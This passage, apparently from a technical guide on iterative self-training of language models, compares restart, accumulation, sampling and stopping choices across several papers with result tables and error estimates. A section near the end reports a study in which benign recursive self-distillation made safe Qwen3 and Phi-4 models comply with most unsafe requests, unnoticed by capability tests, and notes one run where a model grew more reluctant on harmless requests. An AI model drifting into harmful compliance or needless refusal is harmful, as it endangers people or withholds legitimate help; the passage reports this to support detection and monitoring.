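Three rounds use three times as many samples as one, so the team also tried a single round with three times as many solutions per problem. The large model reached 40.3% on MATH this way, compared with 41% after two ordinary rounds and 41.9% after three. Repeated rounds therefore helped slightly more than extra sampling from the original model, but part of the 1.6-point gap between the single large round and three ordinary ones could be variation between training runs. The team gives that explanation for another test, in which training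 on 4,000 problems gave slightly lower accuracy than training on 2,000.

### Think, Prune, Train

Costello, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Think, Prune, Train, Improve*, tested a leaner recipe on small open models. One round works as follows:

1. The current model writes 10 solutions to every problem in the training set, at a temperature of 0.8.
2. A script discards the wrong ones.
3. The script draws a random set of correct solutions, with no more than one per problem. The set contains 2,000 examples for GSM8K and 1,000 for CodeContests, a collection of competitive programming problems.
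4. The developers finetune the *current* model on this set for one epoch, which is a single pass through the data.
5. The new model writes the next round's solutions, and the developers throw the old ones away.

The team replaced the data and fixed the size of the set on purpose. Accumulating several solutions per problem also improved the models, but then a larger training set could have explained the gain. These are the results in per cent, with Google's Gemma-2 models:

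| Model and test | Measure | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, GSM8K | pass@1 | 41.9 | 52.5 | 56.0 | 56.9 | 57.6 |
| | pass@20 | 76.0 | 83.0 | 83.0 | 83.2 | 83.2 |
| 9B, GSM8K | pass@1 | 66.4 | 81.1 | 82.3 | 82.4 | – |
| | pass@20 | 88.4 | 90.0 | 89.4 | 90.2 | – |
| 2B, CodeContests | pass@1 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.14 |
| | pass@50 | 5.7 | 7.1 | 9.2 | 9.2 | 7.9 |
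| 9B, CodeContests | pass@1 | 5.1 | 7.3 | 7.6 | 7.9 | – |
| | pass@50 | 15.0 | 18.5 | 17.8 | 18.5 | – |

On GSM8K, pass@20 rose in the first round and then stayed flat. After that, the models got more reliable on problems they could already solve in 20 attempts, but solved hardly any new ones. The 2B model gained 10.6 points in the first round, 3.5 in the second, and less than one in each of the last two. This looks like saturation, with no sign of overfitting, though the proper check for overfitting would be accuracy on the training problems.

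The tests are also small, so the later gains amount to only a few questions. Costello and colleagues used only 500 of the GSM8K test questions, so the 2B model's 1.6-point gain over its last two rounds equals eight questions. CodeContests has 140 test problems, so the fall in the 2B model's pass@50 from 9.2% to 7.9% is a difference of two problems.

Part of the first gain probably comes from formatting, because an answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference exactly, including its format. Training the 2B model on 2,000 *unfiltered* solutions raised pass@1 from 41.9% to 45.1% but lowered pass@20 from 76.0% to 71.6%. Filtering therefore accounts for most of the 10.6 points, but perhaps not the first three.

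The team also trained the 2B model for a single round on sets of different sizes, which allows a comparison at equal amounts of training data:

| Total solutions | One round | Rounds of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 52.5 | 52.5 |
| 4,000 | 54.8 | 56.0 |
| 6,000 | 51.6 | 56.9 |

As with ReST-EM, repeated rounds did better, and they avoided the drop at 6,000 solutions. Each round drew 2,000 problems at random from a training set of roughly 7,500, so successive rounds probably covered partly different problems, which would also have helped limit overfitting.

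### Restart or continue?

ReST-EM restarts from the original model in every round to limit drift from it. Singh and colleagues tested this choice with a smaller PaLM 2 model specialised for code. Restarting and continuing from the previous round's model gave about the same accuracy on APPS, but restarting did substantially better on HumanEval, which was not used in training.

This result is plausible because a model that continues from the previous round's weights repeats the same problems more often than one that restarts from the original weights. Suppose a run has three rounds of three epochs each, and one easy problem supplies ten answers in every round. By the end, a model that restarts has trained on answers to that problem 30 times, while one that continues has done so 90 times. The extra repetitions add little to its skill on the problem but can displace other abilities. Restarting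 also mostly stopped a model's quirks from growing in Roe and colleagues' experiments with preference training.

Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *B-STaR*, argue for continuing. A model that restarts has to learn everything again in each round, which becomes impractical when the dataset is large or keeps growing. They compared three approaches, with pass@1 in per cent. Some runs checked only the final answer or the unit tests, and others added a trained scorer that rates each step of a solution:

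| Model and test | Restart each round | Continue, long rounds | Continue, new answers every 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 40.5 | 42.8 | 44.0 |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K, with scorer | 46.3 | 46.6 | 46.8 |
| Mistral-7B, MATH | 22.8 | 24.2 | 23.0 |
| Mistral-7B, MATH, with scorer | 24.2 | 24.4 | 23.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, APPS | 14.5 | 15.2 | 17.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K, with scorer | 60.2 | 55.3 | 59.7 |
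| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH, with scorer | 28.2 | 27.2 | 27.8 |

Continuing was ahead with the two older models and restarting was ahead with Llama-3.1, so neither approach is consistently better. The scorer often mattered more than the starting weights. These tests also used the kind of problem the models trained on, where Singh and colleagues found little difference either. They found an advantage for restarting on a different test, but only in one experiment with a 2023 model.

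Evidence from a different setting suggests that a model learns less from its own outputs than another model does. In *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), small transformers learned a numerical task from a million examples that one of them had generated, each the best of 50 candidates. The generator reached 74.1% accuracy after finetuning on these examples. A separately trained model that began at about the same accuracy reached 82.6%, and a model trained from scratch reached 84.0%. Developers can't train a large language model from scratch in every round. Restarting from the original model may recover only part of the benefit of training a different model, because the original is closely related to the generator.

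Continuing is riskier when the model changes a lot in each round. *DEBATE, TRAIN, EVOLVE* (2025) trains a model on the results of debates between copies of itself, without known answers. At a sampling temperature of 1.0, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model lost 2 points on GSM8K in its second round. On GSM-Plus, a harder version of the test, its gain over the starting model shrank from 33.5 points to 13.5. At a temperature of 0.4, the second round kept nearly all of the GSM-Plus gain. The divergence between the models from successive rounds was 0.37 at the higher temperature and 0.19 at the lower one. For models of up to 3 billion parameters, the researchers therefore reduced the temperature from 0.7 in the first round to 0.3 in later ones. Larger models needed no adjustment.

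A compromise is to continue but take only part of each step. Huawei's Pangu team did this in *Pangu Embedded* (2025), where a 7-billion-parameter model learned over several rounds from a separate teacher. After each round, they averaged several checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) and moved the previous round's weights part of the way towards that average:

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ + λ (average of round t's checkpoints − θₜ₋₁)

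At λ = 1, this is ordinary continuing with averaged checkpoints. A smaller λ limits how much any one round can change the model, which is meant to keep it from forgetting what it learned earlier. The teacher was a different model, so the result is only weak evidence of how well merging would work in self-training.

Restarting from the same base model each round doesn't prevent decline if the training data get worse. Guo and colleagues did this for ten generations, and their unfiltered runs still eventually lost compositionality. The decline must have passed from one generation to the next through the text alone, so the choice of data mattered more here than the choice of starting weights.

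The choice between restarting and continuing arises only when rounds are long. Zeng and colleagues point out that if rounds are short enough, and the optimiser (the algorithm that updates the weights) keeps its state between them, the procedure becomes online reinforcement learning. The on-policy methods of 2026 generate new answers at every training step, so they always continue from the current weights. To limit drift with these methods, a developer has to use something other than restarting, such as a slowly moving teacher or a lower learning rate.

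### Replace or accumulate?

In the early experiments on collapse, each round's generated data replaced the data before it. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) showed that this choice causes much of the damage. The researchers trained small language models, of 9 to 125 million parameters, on a collection of simple children's stories. In each round, the latest model wrote a new collection of the same size, and the researchers trained a new model from random starting weights. When the new stories replaced the old ones in the training data, the error on real stories rose every round. The error stayed level or fell when the researchers instead added the new stories to the original ones and all the earlier generated ones.

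Suppose a model estimates a single number w by averaging a batch of noisy measurements. It then generates a new batch by adding fresh noise to its estimate. Let eᵢ be the error that the noise in batch i adds to the estimate, and let V be the average of eᵢ².

If each batch replaces the last, the new estimate is the old one plus eᵢ. The errors therefore add up, and after n rounds the expected squared error is nV.

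If the batches accumulate, the first i − 1 batches average to the old estimate, and the new batch averages to the old estimate plus eᵢ. The new batch makes up only 1/i of the data, so the combined estimate moves by eᵢ/i. The expected squared error after n rounds is therefore

V × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

which never exceeds V × π²/6, or about 1.64V. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved the same result for linear regression with many features.

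Accumulating also gives later models more data, which could explain the benefit by itself. The team therefore considered a third version, where the training set grows just as fast but consists entirely of the latest model's output. Round i then adds V/i, and the total keeps growing, though slowly. Expected squared errors, in multiples of V, are:

| Rounds | Replace | Replace with a growing set | Accumulate |
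|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.50 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.28 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |

The language models behaved the same way. With a growing but fully synthetic set, they still got worse, only more slowly. So accumulation helps both by keeping the original data and by enlarging the training set. The original data doesn't have to stay above a fixed share of the pool. It makes up half of the pool after one generated batch and a tenth after nine, yet the error stays bounded. But image generators in the same study still lost quality with accumulated data, though much more slowly than with replacement.

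This analysis assumes that the data is unfiltered, so each batch is a slightly worse copy of the last. With a filter, later batches may be better than earlier ones, and old data can limit how much a model improves. In the earlier example of a verifier that doubles the ratio of right to wrong answers, the kept answers are 75% right in the first round, 86% in the second and 92% in the third. A student that trains on all three sets gets answers that are 84% right, while one that trains only on the latest gets answers that are 92% right. An exact checker lets no wrong answers through, so keeping old answers has little downside beyond the extra computation.

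Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, combined accumulation with an exact check and restarting. Their models had to write complete video games from one-paragraph descriptions. The team first finetuned Qwen3-14B on 111 human-written games. In each round, the latest model wrote eight versions of each of the 111 games, and a game engine tried to launch them. The team kept up to two different versions per game that launched without errors, added them to the human-written games, and finetuned the original Qwen model again on the whole pool. The launch rate below is for 25 games of four types that never appeared in training:

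| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games that launch (%) | 8.8 | 13.6 | 30.9 | 42.2 |
| New generated games in the pool | – | 67 | 123 | 186 |
| Training descriptions they cover | – | 48 | 77 | 101 |

Here the gain was larger in the second round than in the first, the opposite of the pattern in ReST-EM and Think, Prune, Train. Three repeat runs with different random seeds gave averages of 13.3%, 26.4% and 43.7%, so the pattern isn't due to chance in a single run. One likely reason is that the model failed nearly everywhere at first. Each round added many descriptions to the training set for which no version had launched before, whereas a model that starts at 66% on GSM8K has fewer unsolved problems left to add.

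In one control run, adding 67 exact copies of human-written games instead of the 67 generated ones lowered the launch rate to 5.6%, so a larger training set didn't help by itself. In another, replacing the first round's games with the same number from a later model raised the rate from 13.6% to 22.4%, so the later model wrote more useful training data. Better data from later models is probably also why three rounds of ReST-EM did better than one round with three times the samples.

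Zhou and colleagues also ran two rounds on introductory APPS problems with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the second round raised pass@1 by a further 2.6 points. ReST-EM lost accuracy in its second round on APPS problems. Both methods restarted from the original model, but Zhou and colleagues kept a core of human-written solutions, and their model started at a much lower accuracy, about 20%. Either difference could explain why their second round went better.

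A model's own correct solutions can be better training data than human-written ones. When Singh and colleagues trained on one solution each to the same 5,000 or so MATH problems, the model's own correct solutions gave higher accuracy than human ones. Costello and colleagues found the same for pass@1 with Gemma-2-2B, which reached 52.5% with 2,000 of the model's solutions and 45.5% with 2,000 human ones. But with 6,000 solutions, the human ones gave a higher pass@20, at 85.6% against 81.0%. Human solutions may therefore preserve variety that the model's own solutions lose, and that variety becomes more valuable as the number of rounds grows.

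### How many answers per problem

Limiting the number of answers kept per problem, unlike changing the number sampled, mainly changes the balance between easy and hard problems. If a model solves one problem 90% of the time and another 5% of the time, 32 samples of each yield on average about 29 correct answers to the first and 1.6 to the second, a ratio of 18 to 1. ReST-EM's limit of 10 answers per problem cuts the ratio to about 6 to 1. Keeping one answer per problem removes the imbalance whenever both problems have a correct answer, but the student then trains on only one solution to each. Singh and colleagues got better results with several answers per problem and several rounds than with one answer and one round, though they changed both at once.

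More samples help mainly by finding a first correct answer to hard problems. Zhou and colleagues tested this on APPS by hiding three quarters of the correct programs for each problem while keeping the number of training examples per problem the same. This lowered test accuracy by only 0.03 points, while replacing a quarter of the correct programs with wrong ones lowered it by 1.58 points. A developer can therefore stop sampling a problem once it has a few correct answers and use the remaining computation on unsolved problems.

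The benefit of extra sampling also depends on the filter. Raising the number of samples per problem from 8 to 32 added 1.62 points when the filter required a program to pass every test. When the filter accepted programs that passed at least half the tests but not all, the same increase added 0.31 points, which is within the margin of error. The strict filter with 8 samples also beat the lenient one with 32.

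The best temperature can also change between rounds. Before each round, Zeng and colleagues used 600 training problems to estimate which temperature would give enough different correct answers per problem while letting through few wrong ones. The best temperature rose from 0.5 in the first round to about 1.1 in later ones. A weak model needs a low temperature to produce correct answers, but as it improves, its answers become alike and it needs a higher temperature to vary them. Adjusting the temperature and the scorer's threshold this way raised Mistral-7B's GSM8K accuracy to 53.8%, compared with 46.8% with fixed settings.

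Zeng and colleagues raised the temperature, while *DEBATE, TRAIN, EVOLVE* lowered it. Zeng and colleagues had known answers to check against, which removed most of the extra mistakes that a higher temperature produces. *DEBATE, TRAIN, EVOLVE* had no known answers, so a higher temperature probably put more mistakes into its training data and moved the model further in each round. Raising the temperature is therefore reasonable only with a reliable filter.

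### Whether to add new problems

Even with a fixed set of problems, later rounds can train on ones that earlier rounds didn't cover. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, the generated games covered 48 of the 111 training descriptions in the first round and 101 in the third. On APPS, the number of training problems with at least one fully correct program grew from 527 to 660 between rounds. Once the model has solved every problem it can, further rounds only repeat familiar problems, and a small training set starts to cause overfitting.

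A developer can also choose problems by difficulty. For *Pangu Embedded*, the Huawei team measured how often the current model failed each problem, and favoured problems it failed a little less than half the time. They first compared several training mixtures by their scores on the 2024 AIME: 43.3% for all the data without selection, 45.4% for a mostly easy set, 48.8% for a mostly hard set and 50.4% for a balanced set. Because the team measured difficulty afresh in each round, the selection moved to harder problems as the model improved. A self-training developer needs no extra computation to measure difficulty this way, since the sampling step already shows how often the model fails each problem.

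New problems reduce the risk of overfitting but don't guarantee further gains. On-Policy Self-Training, where the model writes new problems in each round, still stopped improving after about seven rounds. In *Ask to Distill* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model learned to program from a 30-billion-parameter one, using newly written questions in each of three rounds. Average accuracy rose from 29.0% to 40.5% in the first round, then only to 40.8% and 41.0% in the next two, even though the researchers reported the best score they observed in each of those later rounds. They suggest that the student learned most of what it easily could from this teacher in the first round.

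The larger teacher didn't improve between rounds, so new questions could only reveal more of its existing advantage. In self-training, the teacher usually improves but starts with a smaller lead over the student. If accuracy on unseen problems stalls while accuracy on the training problems keeps rising, new problems are the right remedy. If both stall, the teacher needs a better filter or more information, and new problems are unlikely to help much.

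## Deciding when to stop

Accuracy on the target task isn't enough to decide whether to run another round. A plateau can mean either saturation or overfitting, and accuracy can keep rising while the model gets worse at other things.

### What to measure after each round

Before the first round, the developer sets aside two groups of problems with trusted answers: a *validation set* for decisions during the run and a *test set* for the final result. After each round, they measure:

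1. the filter's generation-verification gap on the validation problems
2. pass@1 on the training problems and on the validation problems
3. pass@k on the validation problems at a large k, such as 32
4. accuracy on one task from another domain, such as medical questions for a model that trains on maths

The results usually resemble one of these patterns:

| | Saturation | Overfitting | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
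| Filter's gap | Shrinks towards zero | Often still positive | Near zero or negative, or no filter at all |
| Training accuracy | Levels off | Keeps rising | Falls |
| Validation accuracy | Levels off | Stalls, then falls | Falls |
| pass@k at large k | Levels off or slips | Falls | Falls towards pass@1 |
| Task from another domain | Roughly steady | Often falls first | Falls |
| Remedy | A better verifier or a better-informed teacher | New problems, fewer passes over the data, a restart from the original weights | A strict filter, real data back in the training set, a return to the last good round |

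When an answer key filters the outputs, the accuracy gap between the filtered and unfiltered outputs doesn't close when the gains end, so pass@k minus pass@1 is a better guide. If that difference stays large but neither training nor validation accuracy changes, the model isn't learning from the better answers. The problem is then in the training step, perhaps because there is too little data or the learning rate is too low.

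The value of k, the number of attempts per problem, matters too. In Zhou and colleagues' game-writing experiment, the chance of at least one launchable game in 32 attempts reached 100% in the second round, but the launch rate for a single attempt kept rising in the third. A developer who tracked only the first number would have stopped a round early. Zeng and colleagues prefer a stricter measure, which counts a problem only if the samples include several different correct answers. When they trained Mistral-7B on MATH for nine short rounds, this measure rose and then declined, an early sign that the model was running out of new solutions to learn from.

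Updating the teacher too often can also make training break down, as it did with SDPO. *Spatial-OPSD* (2026) reports the same for a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model, and also reports that gains ended early when the teacher never changed. The model kept improving when the teacher was frozen within each round and updated between rounds.

A workable stopping rule is to end the run after two rounds in a row without a validation gain larger than the noise. One flat round is weak evidence, since a later round sometimes gains more than the first, as it did for Zhou and colleagues. *LoOPSD* (2026) uses a similar rule. Its teacher is the current model with some layers repeated, and rounds continue until no such teacher proves useful in validation or the run reaches a preset limit. The gain from another round may also be too small to justify the compute. *Ask to Distill* reports very small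 gains in later rounds and concludes that one round is the practical choice.

Sometimes it is better to stop only the self-distillation and continue the rest of the training. *RELAY* (2026) combines self-distillation with reinforcement learning on medical questions, using a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Reinforcement learning alone gave a peak validation gain of 9.8 points, and adding self-distillation throughout raised it to 12.3. Stopping self-distillation at step 140, 171 or 200 gave gains between 13.3 and 14.8. The best result came from step 171, which an automatic rule had chosen, but all three stopping points beat continuing self-distillation throughout.

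### How much of a gain is noise

An accuracy p measured on N questions has a standard error of

√( p(1 − p) / N )

The standard error of a 57% accuracy score on 500 questions is about 2.2 points. The 2-billion-parameter model in Think, Prune, Train gained 0.7 points in its last round on a test of this size. That is about a third of the standard error, so it isn't evidence that the round helped.

Both models answered the same questions, so a developer can compare them question by question, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends. Suppose the newer model gets 42 questions right that the older one missed, and misses 38 that the older one got right. The gain is 4 questions out of 500, or 0.8 percentage points. Its standard error is about √(42 + 38) / 500, or 1.8 percentage points, so chance could easily produce a gain this large. Even if only four answers had changed, all for the better,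 four changes would all go in the same direction by chance one time in eight.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that when each model answers each question once, the difference between their scores usually has about the same standard error as a single score. By this rule of thumb, a 0.7-point gain at 57% accuracy would need about 20,000 questions to reach two standard errors.

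Averaging several answers per question is easier than finding 20,000 questions. It reduces the noise from the random draws when a model answers, but not the noise from which questions are on the test. On MATH-500, Wang found that the noise from the questions was typically less than half as large as the noise from the draws. If it is exactly half, 16 answers per question would cut the standard error in the example from 2.2 points to about 1.1, enough to detect a gain of 2 or 3 points but not one of 0.7.

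Scores on very small tests are much noisier. The 2024 AIME has 30 problems, so each problem is worth over 3 percentage points. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) ran nine models 20 times each and found that scores on this test varied by up to 15 percentage points when only the random seed changed.

Training results vary from one random seed to another, and testing one trained model more carefully doesn't remove that variation. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), where AI agents trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, scores usually had a standard deviation of 1 to 3 points across three training seeds, and in one case 6.9. Repeating every round with several seeds takes a lot of compute, but it is worth doing for a round that will decide whether to stop. The game-writing gains were much larger than the variation between seeds, which had a standard deviation of at most 1.6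 points.

### Why the test set can't choose the round

Suppose five rounds produce equally good models, and each measured score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. The best of the five scores will be about 1.7 points too high on average. A developer who runs the test set after every round and reports the best result therefore reports a gain even though the models did not improve.

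Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) measured this effect in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*. For 75 completed finetuning runs, each with 10 to 31 saved checkpoints, they split the test questions in half at random, picked the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on one half, and compared it with the last checkpoint of the run. The chosen checkpoint was 1.33 points better on the half used to choose it but only 0.05 points better on the other half, so nearly all of the apparent gain came from choosing and scoring on the same questions. They chose among checkpoints of a single run, but the same bias arises when a developer chooses among rounds of self-training.

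A separate validation set removes the bias, but one with about 300 problems can reveal a round that lost ten points without being able to rank rounds that differ by one. Choosing by accuracy on a set of about that size gave a result only 0.01 points better than keeping the last checkpoint. When several rounds are within noise of each other, the earliest is the sensible choice because it has had the least opportunity to drift from the original model.

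The validation score should be the accuracy of generated answers, not the loss on reference answers. In the same 60 maths runs, choosing a checkpoint by loss gave a model 0.70 points worse than the last checkpoint. *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) found that validation perplexity, another form of the loss, favoured earlier checkpoints and lowered scores by 1.30 points with one finetuning method and 2.95 with another. Loss can rise because the model phrases correct answers differently from the reference.

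*INFUSER* (2026), which trains a model on questions that another model generates, uses a protocol worth copying. The researchers saved a checkpoint every five iterations, scored each on the same 2,000 validation questions, and ran the benchmarks only on the highest-scoring one. They also left all coding questions out of the validation set, so the coding results did not affect the choice of checkpoint.

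### Gains on the target and losses elsewhere

Wu, Li and Liu (2024), in *Progress or Regress?*, looked at what else changes while accuracy rises. They trained LLaMA2-7B, Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B on common-sense questions, two sets of maths problems and short Python tasks. The first round was always finetuning on the reference answers. After that, the model wrote 50 answers per problem in each round and continued from its latest weights under one of three schemes:

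- *Iterative SFT* (supervised finetuning) trains on the correct answers.
- *Iterative DPO* applies direct preference optimization to pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer.
- *Iterative SFT-DPO* alternates between the two.

All three training schemes raised pass@1, and the gains levelled off or reversed slightly after four or five rounds. LLaMA2-7B gained the most on GSM8K, from 41.6% to 53.9% under iterative SFT. The best scheme depended mostly on how many of the first-round model's sampled answers were correct. When more than half were correct, a scheme that included DPO gave the best result in all eight cases. Otherwise, iterative SFT was best in three of four cases.

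The team then examined the problems that the first-round model had failed but later models solved. They used only Mistral-7B for this and the remaining tests. When allowed up to 64 attempts, the first-round model solved nearly all of these problems. The later rounds had mostly made the model more likely to give answers it could already produce occasionally. This fits the flat pass@20 in Think, Prune, Train.

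Over the rounds, the sampled answers also became more alike in wording, meaning and equations, whether they were correct or incorrect. Iterative DPO kept slightly more variety in meaning than iterative SFT.

Wu and colleagues also tested models trained on GSM8K on algebra problems from MATH, which have five levels of difficulty. Iterative SFT and SFT-DPO lowered accuracy on these problems, while iterative DPO raised it. But the relative difference between the easiest and hardest levels, (level 1 accuracy − level 5 accuracy) / level 1 accuracy, grew under all three schemes. Wu and colleagues conclude that DPO improved on easy problems at the expense of hard ones, but this difference can also grow when a model improves at both levels. For example, if level 1 accuracy rose from 60% to 75% and level 5 accuracy from 20% to 22%, the difference would grow from 67% to 71%. A developer should therefore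 look at accuracy on the hard problems themselves.

### Why training data fills up with easy problems

Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Better, Faster*, found the same decline on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. They first finetuned Qwen2.5 models on 1,000 examples with reasoning written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. The models then wrote their own reasoning for the other training questions, about 8,300 in all. The team compared STaR, which here took one answer per question, with ReST-EM, which took ten, and with their own method, HSIR, which recovers more answers to hard questions. Every round restarted from the original weights. Test accuracy, in per cent, was:

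| Model and method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, STaR | 38.1 | 36.0 | 37.8 | 38.5 |
| 1.5B, ReST-EM | 38.1 | 41.6 | 42.8 | 45.5 |
| 1.5B, HSIR | 38.1 | 45.3 | 46.5 | 46.6 |
| 7B, STaR | 62.5 | 61.2 | 61.0 | 61.6 |
| 7B, ReST-EM | 62.5 | 64.2 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| 7B, HSIR | 62.5 | 67.3 | 67.9 | 68.7 |

Zhong and colleagues extended the 1.5B runs to five rounds. Scores for STaR and ReST-EM rose and then fell, while HSIR's kept rising by smaller and smaller amounts. The team suspects that STaR and ReST-EM overfitted to easy questions. The test has 1,273 questions, so the standard error at these scores is about 1.4 points, and HSIR answered only one more question correctly in the third round than in the second. HSIR's lead over ReST-EM shrank from 3.7 points to 1.1 over the first three rounds. Its clearest advantage is that it reached in one round the score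 that ReST-EM needed three rounds to reach.

Easy questions dominate when the developer keeps every correct answer, and the imbalance adds up over a whole training set. Suppose a model attempts 1,000 problems ten times each. It solves the 500 easy ones in 90% of attempts, the 300 medium ones in 40% and the 200 hard ones in 5%:

| Difficulty | Share of problems | Correct answers kept | Share of training set |
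|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50% | 4,500 | 78% |
| Medium | 30% | 1,200 | 21% |
| Hard | 20% | 100 | 2% |

About 120 of the 200 hard problems contribute nothing, because when each attempt has a 5% chance of success, all ten fail 60% of the time. The student then practises mostly on problems it can already solve. If this makes it better at easy problems but not at hard ones, the next training set will be skewed even further towards easy problems. Stronger models are also affected, but less. The 7B model had no correct answer to more than 500 of the MedQA training questions.

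Ding, Xi and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling*, found that a model's own filtered solutions to MATH problems were shorter than the original ones, covered fewer hard problems and contained fewer improbable tokens. On GSM8K, with one or two attempts per problem, three of their four models ended up worse than after ordinary finetuning on the original data. With more attempts, accuracy rose most in the first round and stopped improving after the third. Adding a reference solution for every problem the model had failed improved accuracy at every number of attempts. The missing hard examples were therefore at least part of the cause, although the reference solutions also brought in outside information.

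HSIR recovers hard examples from failed attempts. A model sometimes reaches the right answer partway through its reasoning and then abandons it. HSIR finds that point, cuts the reasoning there and has the model answer five more times. Of the hardest MedQA questions, which the model had failed in all ten attempts, nearly 70% had at least one attempt that HSIR could use. A second step removes answers with repetitive reasoning. For the 1.5B model, ReST-EM reached 41.6% in the first round. Recovering failed attempts alone raised this to 44.5%, and removing repetitive answers alone raised it to 42.7%. But a model that considers each multiple-choice option in turn may name the right one for no good reason, so some recovered examples probably contain poor reasoning.

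The results outside the training task give the strongest reason to include one in every round. Zhong and colleagues trained the 7B model on GSM8K with an iterative form of DPO called IRPO, and tested it on MedQA:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, IRPO | 91.4 | 92.0 | 91.9 |
| MedQA, IRPO | 52.6 | 48.4 | 41.3 |
| MedQA, HSIR with DPO | 53.5 | 53.6 | 53.5 |

The model trained with IRPO lost 11.3 points on medical questions, about eight standard errors, over the same rounds in which its GSM8K score seemed only to level off. The version with HSIR lost nothing, so repeated DPO doesn't inevitably cause this decline.

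### A safe model that became unsafe

Training a model on its own outputs can change its other behaviour even more than its accuracy in another domain. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (October 2026) trained two 14-billion-parameter models, Qwen3 and Phi-4, on their own answers to 20 harmful requests. Both models initially refused every request or answered it safely. The teacher was the current model with a short cue added to its prompt, either "Excellent" or "I like Owls", and the student was trained to match the teacher without the cue in its own prompt. The weights changed after every answer, and the changed model became the next teacher.

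Adding the cues to the prompt left the original models' compliance with harmful requests about the same or lowered it. Repeated training, however, made the models much more compliant on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe questions that were not in the training data. With "Excellent" as the cue and the teacher writing the answers, the share of questions the model complied with rose from 31% to 97% for Qwen3 and from 26% to 94% for Phi-4. This took only six passes over the 20 requests for Qwen3 (120 updates) and four for Phi-4 (80 updates). When the student wrote the answers, the share rose less, to between 47% and 57%.

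Mixing in ordinary requests, such as asking how many days a leap year has, didn't reliably prevent the effect. These are compliance rates on SORRY-Bench, in per cent, with "Excellent" as the cue:

| Training requests | Qwen3, teacher writes | Qwen3, student writes | Phi-4, teacher writes | Phi-4, student writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 31 | 31 | 26 | 26 |
| 10 harmful, 10 ordinary | 84 | 48 | 94 | 98 |
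| 5 harmful, 15 ordinary | 72 | 14 | 90 | 75 |
| Specially selected ordinary requests only | 83 | 53 | 70 | 70 |

Randomly chosen ordinary requests had no such effect on their own. For the last row, the team searched for harmless requests whose updates would push the model towards answering harmful ones. A developer wouldn't do this deliberately, but the result shows that checking the training data for harmful content can't rule out the problem.

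A more realistic version replaced the fixed cue with comments from a simulated user, played by another model. This user had instructions to accept refusals and be positive, and at first it praised the refusals. Qwen3's compliance still rose from 31% to as much as 64%. The effect also grew with model size. The smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, became slightly less compliant, while the one with 32 billion gained 64 percentage points.

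Two controls suggest that the repetition causes the change. Compliance didn't rise when the team kept the teacher frozen at its original weights, or when they finetuned the models directly on the original safe answers. They tentatively suggest that the cue slightly changes the probabilities of the first few words of an answer, where safety training has most of its effect, and that each update adds to the change. When the cue was an instruction not to help, compliance fell or stayed about the same.

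Ordinary capability tests didn't reveal any of this. Scores on GSM8K and on IFEval, a test of following instructions, didn't fall in the models that had become compliant. Their answers broke down after longer training, for example into repetitions of the cue, so a developer who watched only for collapse would have noticed the problem too late.

The study covers only two model families, up to 32 billion parameters. The team reported the checkpoints at which the models were most compliant, so the figures show the effect's potential strength rather than its typical strength. The training sets were also tiny and unusual. Nobody has shown that the effect occurs when a developer distils a model on coding or maths problems to improve its skills, and the team lists this as an open question. Roe and colleagues' finding that most traits fade over repeated finetuning doesn't answer that question, because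 their ordinary finetuning runs restarted from the initial model and gave the teacher no cue. Until someone tests this, a developer whose teacher is a changing copy of the student should assume that the risk exists.

### Behaviours to check besides the target score

Refusals should be tested with both harmful requests, which the model should decline, and harmless ones, which it should answer. Qwen3's fall from 31% to 14% in one of the mixed runs shows that repeated training can also make a model more reluctant. The test requests should be new to the model, since the 20 in its training data would cover too little. The other checks are instruction-following, accuracy in a second domain, accuracy on the hardest problems, answer length, and the share of answers that are broken or repetitive. If the filter uses the model's confidence, calibration should be checked too.

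*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a way to tell real drift from noise. The developer asks the old and new models the same questions and compares their answers question by question. They also compare two sets of answers from one unchanged model, where any difference must be noise. Before looking at the results, they decide how large a change they will accept.

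Each round's model should be compared with the original model as well as with the previous round's. When a model complies with 31% of 440 unsafe requests, the standard error is about 2.2 points. A 3-point rise in a single round is therefore hard to distinguish from noise, but after five such rounds the model complies with 46% of the requests.

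## Small training sets and larger models

A developer with few training problems can easily sample more solutions to each one. ReST-EM kept up to 10 correct programs for each of 2,342 introductory APPS problems, giving a training set of at most 23,420 programs. The model still sees the same 2,342 problems in every epoch and every round.

### Why more solutions add little

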